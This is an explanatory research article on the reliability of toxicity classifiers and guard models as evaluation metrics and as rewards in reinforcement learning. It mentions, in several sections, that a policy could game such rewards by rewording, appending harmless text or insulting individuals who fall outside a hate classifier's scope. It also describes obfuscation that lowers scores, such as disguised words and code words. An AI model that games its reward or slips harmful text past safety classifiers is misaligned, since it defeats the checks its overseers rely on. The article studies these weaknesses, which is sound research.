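# How reliable are toxicity classifiers as scoring functions and as rewards in reinforcement learning?

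## What does a toxicity classifier's score mean?

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a text and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, estimating how likely the text is to be toxic. The most common definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of the discussion. News publishers and platforms adopted such classifiers to moderate comment sections, and researchers later began using them too. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's classifier. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to filter training data for language models in 29.

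The score can also be used to train a language model through reinforcement learning. The model being trained (the policy) writes a text, a scoring function gives it a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward texts more likely. When the scoring function is a toxicity classifier, a low toxicity score gives a high reward. Most set-ups also subtract from the reward a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of the model it started from.

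### From annotated comments to a score

Toxicity classifiers start from human ratings of comments. According to ModsysML's *Google*, a page that reproduces Jigsaw's documentation, between 3 and 10 paid raters read each comment and mark whether it is toxic. The label is the share who say yes, so a comment that six out of ten raters call toxic gets a label of 0.6.

The raters use a slightly different definition of toxicity from the one Jigsaw publishes. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave the conversation, while the annotation instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic if it meets either condition. Raters can therefore mark a crude joke as toxic even if it is unlikely to make anyone leave and so doesn't meet the published definition.

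A neural network then learns to predict the labels. For each text it computes a logit *z*, which can be any number, positive or negative, and the sigmoid function squashes the logit into a score *s* between 0 and 1:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −4 gives 0.02. During training the network adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy between the score and the label *y*:

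loss = −[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)]

For a comment with the label 0.6, this loss is smallest at *s* = 0.6, so a network that learned its task perfectly would return the share of raters who would call the text toxic.

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a production model of this type. The model processes raw bytes instead of a fixed vocabulary of words, which helps with misspellings and emojis. Its training data was 38 million labelled records, most of them English. Jigsaw launched it in December 2021 for ten new languages and kept the existing English model. Other groups also train on rater shares, including Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), who built their own classifier from BERT, a small pretrained language model, for *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*.

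Some classifiers learn from a cruder label. Jigsaw released its first public training set for a contest on the data-science site Kaggle. Each label in that set is 0 or 1, depending on whether most annotators said "toxic", according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. A network trained on such labels estimates the chance that most raters would call a comment toxic, rather than the share who would. If any given reader has an 80% chance of finding a comment toxic, the expected share is 0.8, but the chance that at least six of ten readers call it toxic is 0.97. If that reader's chance is 30%, the chance of such a majority is 0.05. A classifier trained on majority labels and one trained on rater shares can therefore give the same comment quite different scores and both be right.

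### The main tools

Perspective API, Jigsaw's classifier, has been free to use since 2017 and covers 18 languages. It returns a toxicity score along with scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Users send it text over the internet and have never had access to the model itself, so when the service ends after 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to score new text with it or repeat an experiment that used it as a reward. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which can still be used for comparison.

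The most used open alternative is Unitary's Detoxify. Its developers trained it on data from three Jigsaw contests, so it inherits Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. It covers seven languages. According to its documentation, swear words raise the score whatever the author's tone or intent. Anyone can download the weights and keep a fixed version, which makes Detoxify attractive as a reward because training a policy requires scoring a very large number of texts.

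A third tool grew out of Dynabench, a platform on which people write test cases against a live model. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) started with a RoBERTa model, a successor of BERT, trained on eleven older datasets. In each of four rounds, they asked trained annotators to write texts that the model would misclassify, then retrained it on those texts. From the second round on, half of the new texts were small edits that reversed the correct label, such as negating an attack on a group. The annotators produced about 41,000 texts, 54% of them hateful, and accuracy on HateCheck, a separate suite of test cases, rose from 60% in the first round to 95% in the fourth. The version on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Facebook's *LFTW R4 Target*, has 125 million parameters and more than a million downloads a month.

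This model detects hate, which Vidgen and colleagues define as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. They exclude abuse of men, white people and heterosexuals. An insult aimed only at one person's intelligence is not hateful by their definition, though it is toxic by Jigsaw's. A policy that learned to belittle individual users could therefore, in principle, receive a good reward from a perfectly accurate hate classifier.

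Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models that judge a text against a written safety policy (rules in plain language, unrelated to the "policy" of reinforcement learning). The probability that the model assigns to the verdict "unsafe" can serve as a score. The user supplies the rules in the prompt, so the definition of toxicity is explicit and easy to change. But as Hartmann and colleagues point out, whoever writes the prompt also controls the definition, and people rarely record versions of their prompts carefully. Two studies that report using the same guard model may therefore have measured different things.

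### Thresholds, errors and calibration

To count toxic texts, a researcher has to pick a threshold, the score above which a text is classified as toxic. A harmless text above the threshold is a false positive, and a toxic text below it is a false negative. In slides presented at the Data Council conference, Jigsaw reported that a naively trained model gave the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82. The sentence is a false positive at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9, though the score is equally wrong in both cases. False negatives often occur because a writer has disguised toxic language, for example by misspelling a slur or replacing letters with digits.

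Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so the best value depends on which error is worse. Jigsaw recommended 0.7 or 0.9 to social scientists who study harassment. For researchers who filter training data, it recommended 0.9 or 0.95, because a low threshold would remove too many harmless texts about minorities. Studies of language models mostly use 0.5.

A toxicity classifier's scores can be good in two ways. First, they can rank texts well, with toxic texts scoring higher than harmless ones. Ranking is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Lees and colleagues report an AUC of 0.974 for the English Perspective model on comments sent to the API. Second, the scores can be calibrated, meaning that they match how often texts are toxic. For example, 70% of the texts that a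 calibrated classifier scores at 0.7 are toxic. A classifier can rank texts well without being calibrated. If all of a calibrated classifier's scores were divided by ten, the order of the texts and the AUC would stay the same, but 70% of the texts scored at 0.07 would be toxic.

### How RealToxicityPrompts turns scores into metrics

Most claims that one language model is less toxic than another rest on a single benchmark, *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*. To build it, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took sentences from a large corpus of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored them with Perspective API. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so the researchers drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, and so on), for a total of 100,000 sentences, half of which scored above 0.5. They then split each sentence in half, into a prompt and its original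 continuation, and scored the halves separately. Usually only one half is toxic, so only about 22,000 of the prompts score 0.5 or higher.

To test a language model, researchers give it a prompt and let it write a continuation of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). They repeat this 25 times per prompt and score each continuation without the prompt. Three metrics condense the results, and Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, set them out side by side:

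- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations crosses the threshold of 0.5.
- Toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that cross the threshold. It comes from HELM, a benchmark suite that compares many language models on the same tests.

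Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability describe a model at its worst, while toxic fraction describes it on average. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. The second figure means that 48% of prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25, so the share of all continuations that were toxic could be much lower. For example, if each continuation has a 3% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the toxic fraction is 0.03, but the chance that at least one of 25 crosses is 1 − 0.97^25, or 53%. A single false positive among the 25 is also enough to mark a prompt as a failure.

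The number of continuations matters just as much. HELM draws five per prompt, which lowers the toxicity probability from 53% to 14% at the same 3% chance. Pozzobon and colleagues also note that HELM counts identical toxic continuations only once, and that it uses Perspective's score for the first passage of a text, while the original protocol uses the score for the whole text. They conclude that HELM's toxicity figures are not comparable with those of studies that follow the original protocol. Scores also depend on when they were collected, because Jigsaw has retrained the API over the years, often without notice.

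### What does a score of 0.7 stand for?

Welbl and colleagues describe Perspective's scores as calibrated probabilities that a text is toxic. On their account, a text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but the scores don't indicate which text is worse. A mildly rude comment that every reader recognises as rude can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half of them miss.

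Gehman and colleagues also treat the score as a probability, because Jigsaw passes the network's raw output through isotonic regression. This procedure uses labeled texts to fit a rising step function from raw outputs to the observed frequency of toxic labels. It can stretch and compress the scale but never reverses the order of two texts.

Jigsaw explains the score slightly differently. A Detoxify user's question on GitHub quotes it as saying that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. The reply described Detoxify's scores as similar probabilities and suggested 0.7 as a first threshold. Jigsaw's explanation is about the readers of one text, while calibration is about many texts. If ten comments each score 0.7, seven in ten readers might find each comment toxic, or all readers might find the same seven comments toxic and the other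 three harmless. Readers disagree about the comments only in the first case, but a calibration check on majority labels could not confirm that this case holds.

Contrary to all of these readings, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) argue in *Toxic Bias* that the score has no absolute meaning and works only with a threshold. Hartmann and colleagues go further and argue that the score corresponds to no real-world quantity, whether prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators. Their main evidence is that, according to Jigsaw's documentation, the company normalised the scores on a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic, a mix that no real comment section or language model produces.

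The chance that a text with a given score is toxic depends on how common toxic texts are in the collection. Suppose a score of 0.7 is exactly right on a dataset in which half the texts are toxic, so that 70% of the texts with that score are toxic. The odds that such a text is toxic are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. In a collection where only 1% of texts are toxic, the overall odds of toxicity fall from 1 to 0.01/0.99. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a text with a score of 0.7 fall by the same factor, to 2.33 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.024. That is a probability of 2.3%, so about 23 of every thousand texts with a score of 0.7 would be toxic.

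| Score | Half of all texts toxic | One in ten toxic | One in a hundred toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% |

The calculation assumes that the two collections differ only in their proportions of toxic and harmless texts. In real collections, the toxic and harmless texts themselves also differ, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Still, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) measured a gap in the same direction on election tweets in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, where a score near 0.7 matched a probability of about 0.2 that a tweet was abusive.

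Gehman, Welbl and Hartmann all describe the same normalisation, so they disagree less than they seem to. A score can only be calibrated to a particular dataset. Jigsaw did calibrate the score, as Gehman and Welbl say, but Hartmann is right that the calibration does not carry over to texts with a different share of toxic ones. Hartmann's point matters more for reinforcement learning, because that share changes during training. If the training works, the policy writes fewer toxic texts over time, and a score of 0.7 late in the run is weaker evidence of toxicity than the same score at the start.

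Vidgen and colleagues describe classifier scores as usually ordinal but not interval. A higher score goes with a higher chance of abuse, but twice the score does not mean twice the chance. An ordinal score is enough to pick the less toxic of two texts, but averaging scores also assumes that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in toxicity. Expected maximum toxicity relies on this assumption because it averages scores over prompts, and so does reinforcement learning when it uses the scores to raise an average reward. If the reward is one minus the score, a drop in score from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the reward as much as a drop from 0.3 to 0.1, even though the two changes may seem very different to a human reader.

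## How do toxicity classifiers behave on short texts?

In experiments with language models, researchers mostly score short texts, in which each word has more effect on the score. A continuation in RealToxicityPrompts has at most 20 tokens, or about 15 English words. The comments Jigsaw trained its models on tend to be longer. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) reports an average length of 56.5 words in a sample of 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, the archive behind one of Jigsaw's Kaggle contests.

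### How one word can decide the score

Suppose a simple classifier starts from a logit of −2, adds 4.5 for a swear word and subtracts 0.1 for each harmless word. A five-word text with one swear word gets a logit of −2 + 4.5 − 4 × 0.1 = 2.1, which gives a score of 0.89. A 50-word text with the same swear word gets −2 + 4.5 − 49 × 0.1 = −2.4, which gives a score of 0.08. Real classifiers are neural networks in which words interact, so harmless words don't offset a swear word this predictably. But in a very short text, the network has little besides the swear word to base its score on.

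AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that Perspective API gave a toxicity score of 0.93 to a six-word comment that called another comment stupid. When the testers disguised that word in a way human readers would not notice, the score fell to 0.24. In logits, the score dropped from 2.6 to −1.2, so nearly all the evidence of toxicity came from a single word.

One word can also make a friendly text look toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) had 17,280 people rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five ratings per comment. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, though all five raters found it not at all toxic. The researchers examined 100 comments that Perspective had scored far above the human ratings and found that 82 had scored high because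 of profanity that the raters did not find toxic. Spacing also changed the score, from 0.21 for a swear word fused with its neighbours to 0.93 for the same words with spaces between them.

### Identity terms in short comments

Identity terms can affect a score in the same way as swear words, as in the sentence about a gay and lesbian film festival that scored 0.82. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect in the first public version of Perspective and in a later one that Jigsaw had corrected for bias. One of the paper's measures is the probability that a toxic text that does not mention a group scores higher than a harmless text that does. A good classifier comes close to 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

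On simple sentences generated from templates, the first model scored 0.43 for the word "homosexual", which is worse than guessing, 0.57 for "gay" and 0.67 for "lesbian". The corrected model scored 0.91, 0.84 and 0.98 for the same words.

The researchers then used 1.8 million real comments, 450,000 of which had labels for the identities they mentioned. They reported results for comments under 100 characters and for all comments. The first model was more biased on the short comments. Among short comments that mentioned homosexual people, the scores of toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost entirely. The set of all comments includes the short ones, so the true difference between short and long comments is probably larger than the reported one.

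The cause was the training data. Google's teaching page *Pinpointing the Bias* says that Jigsaw had checked the raters' labels for accuracy before users discovered the false positives. A second audit found that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labeled toxic. A network trained on such data can learn to treat the term itself as a sign of toxicity, even if every label is right. According to Borkan and colleagues, Dixon and colleagues found in 2018 that this imbalance was more common among short comments. Short comments also contain fewer other words that the network can associate with the label.

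To correct the bias, Jigsaw added harmless comments, most of them short, that mention the affected terms to the training data, until the share of toxic comments was similar to that for other words. Bias on short comments fell to roughly the level for comments overall. Borkan and colleagues saw much less change across the full set, and they suggest that the correction may not have carried over to longer comments. Results did not improve for some groups, such as black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless comments. This comparison supports the view that the training data caused the bias.

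A year later, *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reported less progress. Users had complained that Perspective was more likely to rate short inputs as toxic, and a table of scores from August 2017 had shown the effect of identity terms. When the researchers queried the then-current model, its scores were very similar to those in the 2017 table.

The two findings are compatible because a harmless sentence's score can drop below those of toxic sentences and still be far above those of other harmless ones. Another of Borkan and colleagues' measures shows this for the word "gay". In the corrected model, a harmless template sentence with the word outscored a harmless sentence about another group about 97% of the time, only slightly less than the 98% in the first model. The correction therefore helps moderators separate toxic from harmless comments, but it does much less for anyone comparing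 harmless texts with each other, as reinforcement learning does once a policy rarely writes anything toxic.

### Does missing context explain the errors?

Some short texts are ambiguous to anyone who sees them alone. Xenos and colleagues give the example "Keep the hell out", which seems hostile until the reader knows that the previous post asked for the title of a "hell out" movie. If most classifier errors were like this, people who saw only the text would make them too, and a better classifier would not help.

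The ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected are evidence against this explanation. Like Perspective, their participants saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, but all five recognised the compliment with the swear word as harmless. The text therefore contained enough information in this case, and the classifier failed to use it.

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) tested how context affects toxicity labels. Two separate groups of annotators labelled 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, averaging 100 characters each. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion title. Each comment received three judgements per group, which the researchers averaged and rounded to "toxic" or "not toxic". With context, the label changed for 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine became toxic and four became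 not toxic.

The figure of 5.2% understates the importance of context, because most of the comments were plainly harmless with or without it. The group without context labelled 11 comments as toxic and the group with context labelled 16, but only seven comments were in both sets. The groups therefore disagreed on 13 of the 20 comments that at least one of them labelled as toxic. Nine of those 13 were toxic only to the group with context, and four only to the group without it.

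Some of these changes may have nothing to do with context. Two groups of three annotators would disagree about some comments even if both saw the same thing, and the experiment couldn't measure how often because it had no second group without context. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because if context were equally likely to change a label either way, there would be about a 13% chance that at least nine of 13 changes were from non-toxic to toxic. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in a larger experiment, where annotators labelled 0.6% of 10,000 comments as toxic without context and 1.5% of another 10,000 with it.

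In the follow-up on Civil Comments, Xenos and colleagues showed new annotators 10,000 posts together with the parent post and compared their ratings with the original ratings, which were made without it. With context, the share of raters who called a post toxic fell for 24.3% of posts and rose for 9.6%, the opposite direction from the first study. When the researchers converted these shares to yes-or-no labels, 94.7% of posts kept the same label, almost the same proportion as in the first study.

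Part of this reversal may come from the design. Each post had ten original ratings but only five new ones, and ten raters are more likely than five to include a dissenter. Suppose every rater has a 5% chance of calling a post toxic, with or without context. The share calling it toxic would then be higher among the ten raters than among the five for 31% of posts and lower for 21%, even though context has no effect. In both studies, context changed about one label in twenty, but the results don't settle whether it makes comments seem more or less toxic.

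Giving the classifier context has helped modestly at best. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues placed the parent comment before the comment being scored, Perspective's AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.82, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each test set contained only about 30 toxic comments, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. Xenos and colleagues found a clearer benefit on posts for which context had changed the share of "toxic" ratings by at least 0.2. Adding the parent comment reduced Perspective's average error on those posts, though the error remained higher than on other posts.

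### What changes with 20-token continuations?

Context could change more labels for continuations than the 5% measured for forum comments. A forum reply is usually a complete statement, while a continuation in RealToxicityPrompts often starts mid-sentence, and the standard protocol scores it without the prompt. In an example from the instructions Welbl and colleagues gave their human raters, the prompt is "Poor people don't deserve to live". The continuation "in nice houses" is toxic because it completes a toxic statement, while "in squalor" is not. A classifier that receives only "in nice houses" cannot detect the toxicity.

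Welbl and colleagues list three problems with scoring such continuations:

- Twenty tokens may be too few to judge whether a text is toxic.
- A cut after a fixed number of tokens can fall in the middle of a word and leave a fragment such as "ass", which can trigger the classifier.
- Perspective's training data consists of forum and discussion comments, so any text from a language model is outside the classifier's intended use.

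Even rare fragments could distort the benchmark. If one continuation in 200 ended in a fragment that crossed the threshold, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 1 − 0.995^25, or about 12%.

To avoid these problems, Welbl and colleagues repeated their evaluation with continuations of up to 100 tokens and removed any incomplete sentence at the end. They compared a standard 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on web text to versions whose training data excluded documents above a given Perspective score. The table shows the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts.

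| Training data | Up to 20 tokens | Up to 100 tokens, complete sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Documents above 0.2 removed | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Documents above 0.1 removed | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Documents above 0.05 removed | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Measured toxicity fell when the continuations were longer, even though a longer text gives a model more opportunities to write something toxic. This suggests that many of the high scores for 20-token continuations came from their being short or being cut off. The order of the models stayed the same, and Welbl and colleagues describe the results as similar overall. But the most strongly filtered model's toxicity probability was 2.6 times lower than the standard model's with 20 tokens, and about nine times lower with longer texts. False alarms may have made up a larger share of the filtered model's high scores, because it wrote fewer truly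 toxic texts.

The researchers lengthened the continuations and removed incomplete sentences at the same time, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Removing an unfinished last sentence can also delete toxic words. A few scores rose. For example, the toxicity probability on toxic prompts went from 0.76 to 0.80 for a standard model combined with PPLM, a method that steers a model away from toxic text during generation.

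Welbl and colleagues also report that Perspective tends to agree better with human raters on longer continuations, though their appendix supports this only in part. They grouped continuations from the standard model by length (under 50 words, 50 to 69 and 70 to 89) and computed the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the average human rating. For toxic prompts, the correlation was low in the group under 50 words, but for non-toxic prompts it was similar at all three lengths.

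The evidence for toxic prompts is limited because only a quarter of the 300 continuations per model came from them, an average of about 25 for each of the three length groups. The shortest group also includes texts of up to 49 words, about three times the length of the benchmark's usual 20-token continuations, so the comparison provides little evidence about texts of that usual length. The results may differ between the two kinds of prompt because the human raters saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity. After a toxic prompt, a few innocent-looking words can add to the toxicity, as in the example about nice houses.

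### Length limits in research

Some researchers exclude very short and very long texts. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022) collected 2.2 billion comments and dropped those with fewer than 15 or more than 300 characters. Together with a filter for English, this left 1.8 billion. The paper attributes the length limits to known limitations of toxicity models on short and very long text, citing the 2021 survey of 17,280 participants. That survey breaks down Perspective's accuracy by score range and its best thresholds by demographic group and individual rater, but it doesn't test for comment length. The limits of 15 and 300 characters are therefore a convention that isn't based on measurement.

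The lower limit also excludes few of the short texts that cause problems. "You are an idiot" (16 characters), the compliment with the swear word (27) and AlgorithmWatch's six-word comment (32) all pass. Borkan and colleagues found the larger bias on comments under 100 characters, and most of those would probably pass too.

The upper limit is hard to justify for Perspective. An average Civil Comments post of 56.5 words has more than 300 characters, so the rule excludes many texts of typical length for Jigsaw's own data. The software doesn't require the limit either, since Perspective accepts about 20,000 characters per request according to *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023). *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), which presents a large collection of 4chan posts, makes the opposite assumption about long texts. The researchers chose Perspective because its training comments had no length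 limit, while other tools were trained mostly on short tweets. They therefore expected better results on forum posts but did not test this.

Another way to avoid short texts is to combine them. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) joined all of each user's posts, removed duplicates and gave each user one toxicity score. This gives the classifier more words, but the score may depend on how much a user has written as well as on how toxic the posts are.

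In reinforcement learning, researchers can't discard short texts, because every text the policy writes needs a reward. Giving very short outputs a fixed reward would avoid unreliable scores, but it would teach the policy to write more or fewer of them, depending on whether the fixed reward is higher or lower than the rewards for longer texts.

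## Do scores stay consistent from one sentence to the next?

A classifier that scored every text 0.2 too high would still rank texts correctly, so the error would make little difference in reinforcement learning. Errors that vary between similar texts do more harm, because a policy can then raise its reward by changing its wording and not its meaning. A consistent score has to meet four demands:

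1. Texts with the same meaning get the same score.
2. A sentence that negates or criticises a toxic claim does not score like the claim itself.
3. Adding harmless text to an insult does not erase the insult from the score.
4. The score of a whole text follows from the scores of its parts by a stable rule.

Researchers have found violations of all four demands, though in different classifiers, and the evidence varies in quality. Meeting the demands would not make a classifier accurate. For example, a classifier that returned 0.5 for every text would meet all of them except the second.

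### Paraphrases

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested whether guard models give similar scores to texts that have the same meaning but different wording. A small language model answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about minority groups, rephrased each answer in several ways, and discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. Six guard models then gave every version a safety score, where 1 means safe, the reverse of a toxicity score. The table shows how often at least one paraphrase scored on the opposite side of 0.5 from the original answer.

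| Guard model | Original clearly unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Original in between | Original clearly safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Flips are unsurprising when the original score is close to the threshold. But for at least a third of the answers it had rated clearly unsafe, every guard model also rated at least one paraphrase safe. Clearly safe ratings almost never changed.

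The rates for unsafe answers probably overstate the problem. An answer counts as flipped if even one paraphrase gets a different result, so using more paraphrases raises the rate. The language model may also have softened offensive answers while rephrasing them and missed the change when checking its own work. The rates include round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%, so there were probably few unsafe answers.

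These doubts don't apply to a pair of refusals that one guard model scored. The model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Both are harmless, though they differ slightly in meaning. The word "unsafe" probably lowered the second score.

Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned the guard models to give all versions of an answer the same score. When that score was the average across versions, flips became rare, but the models drifted towards calling everything safe and became slightly less accurate on human-labelled answers. A better target ignored a few unusually high or low scores and otherwise leaned slightly towards "unsafe". With this target, the flip rate averaged over the three columns fell from 28–51% to 7–25%, and accuracy rose slightly for five of the six models.

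The improvement carried over only partly to styles that the models had not seen in training, such as legal language and pirate talk. For the larger versions of Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, flips of clearly unsafe answers became rarer in these styles, but the rate of flips for clearly safe answers rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian. Some of these flips may be justified, since a pirate version of a polite answer could well contain an insult.

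Perspective API's sensitivity to swear words violates the first demand too. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) cite a 2018 test in which adding a swear word to "You are great" raised the score from 0.03 to 0.82. They also designed a benchmark to expose Perspective's weaknesses, and a later version of the API rated all 18 of the benchmark's harmless sentences with swear words as toxic.

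Changing a word can also hide toxicity from a classifier. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (Mihaljević and Steffen, 2023) took 89 openly antisemitic German posts and replaced the words for Jews with a code word common in such posts. The number of posts with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 69 to 49, although readers who know the code would understand them the same way.

### The same insult in two languages

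Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, according to Hartmann and colleagues, citing a 2021 paper by Ghosh and colleagues. Jigsaw released a newer multilingual model in December 2021, so the gap may have narrowed. Nogara and colleagues found the opposite error in German, which Perspective rates as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

Toxicity scores are hard to compare across languages because the texts themselves may differ. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) therefore used Perspective to score the same GPT-4 responses twice, first in their original language and then after translation into English. The responses were to 20 prompts that ask for an insult, translated into the languages Perspective supports. German responses averaged 0.60 in German and 0.40 in English, and Portuguese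 responses averaged 0.53 and 0.38. The average for Italian responses instead rose from 0.31 to 0.38 after translation.

Translation can also make a text milder or harsher. When the researchers put the English responses through the same step, the model paraphrased them and their average score hardly changed (0.41 before and 0.39 after). This suggests that the large drop for German came mostly from Perspective. But for the ten prompts that had produced the most toxic responses in a general dataset, paraphrasing alone lowered the English average from 0.42 to 0.25, a larger drop than translation caused for German. The results for these ten prompts can't separate an error in the classifier from a change in the text.

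### Negation

Inserting "not" before an insult usually negates it, but often has little effect on the score. One well-known test comment (Hosseini et al., 2017) is about climate change and ends by calling anyone who disagrees an idiot. *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) reports that Perspective scored the comment 0.95, and still scored it 0.80 when the ending was changed to "not an idiot".

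Alexiou and Mertoguno try to correct such errors without changing the classifier. Their method splits a comment into segments with and without negation, has the classifier score each one, and combines the scores:

score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂(1 − *s*₂) + … + *w*ₙ(1 − *s*ₙ)

Here *s* is a segment's score and *w* is its share of the comment's words. The sum uses *s* for segments without negation and 1 − *s* for negated ones, because the method treats "not" as a logical operator that reverses a value. The method doesn't reverse negated segments that score 0.5 or less. Otherwise "not changing", which scores 0.034, would count as 0.966 and make a harmless comment look toxic. The table applies the formula to the climate comment.

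| Segment | Words | Classifier's score | Value in the formula | Value × share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Climate change is happening and it is" | 7 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.023 |
| "not changing" | 2 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| "in our favor. If you think differently you are" | 9 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| "not an idiot" | 3 | 0.932 | 0.068 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to 0.087, slightly less than the 0.107 that Alexiou and Mertoguno report. Most of the drop from 0.80 comes from averaging by word count, not from the negation. If "not an idiot" kept its score of 0.932, the sum would still be only 0.21, because the segment contains three of the 21 words. The averaging can also lower the score of a real insult if the comment has a negation somewhere else.

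In a larger test, the researchers automatically inserted "not" before the most toxic words in 800 comments from two Jigsaw test sets. Perspective scored only 0.3% of the altered comments below 0.5. The formula raised this share to 82% in one set and 87% in the other. A second method, which replaced negated words with their opposites, raised it to only about 40%, partly because a thesaurus lists no opposites for many swear words.

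This test counts every altered comment as harmless, but many are not. Putting "not" before single words can produce garbled but still hostile text, and Alexiou and Mertoguno note that some comments kept other highly toxic words. Perspective's true error rate is therefore lower than 99.7%. The formula's success is also hard to judge, because a classifier that scored every text 0 would have passed perfectly. The paper's web references date from 2022, so the Perspective scores may be several years older than the paper.

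### Criticism of a toxic claim

A writer can also reject a toxic claim by criticising it. Mihaljević and Steffen studied this with 3,642 German Telegram and Twitter posts written during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 19% of the posts expressed or discussed antisemitism, and annotators recorded whether each of these supported it, criticised it or took no clear position. The critical posts had the highest median scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, insult and identity attack. The supportive posts scored about the same as the neutral ones.

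However, the two groups of posts differ in more than stance. Almost 95% of the Telegram posts about antisemitism supported it, while more than 70% of the tweets criticised it, so the comparison is largely between platforms. The researchers also selected the tweets by keywords related to antisemitism, whereas about half of the antisemitic Telegram posts used codes and did not mention Jews. Critical posts may therefore have scored higher because they named the subject openly. Even so, a classifier that recognised stance should not have rated critical posts as more toxic.

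The problem is clearer in two short statements about the Holocaust. One calling it unique in its contempt for humanity scored 0.79 for toxicity, while "The Holocaust did not happen" scored 0.13. Their identity attack scores were even further apart, at 0.93 and 0.07. The condemnation contains the word "contempt", while the denial contains no rude words. Any threshold that flags the denial also flags the condemnation, though two sentences can't establish how common such reversals are.

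### Harmless additions

*No offence, Bert* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2023) shows that adding positive text to the end of a toxic message can sharply lower its score, even though a human reader would still see the insult. This weakness becomes more serious when a policy can earn a reward by adding such text.

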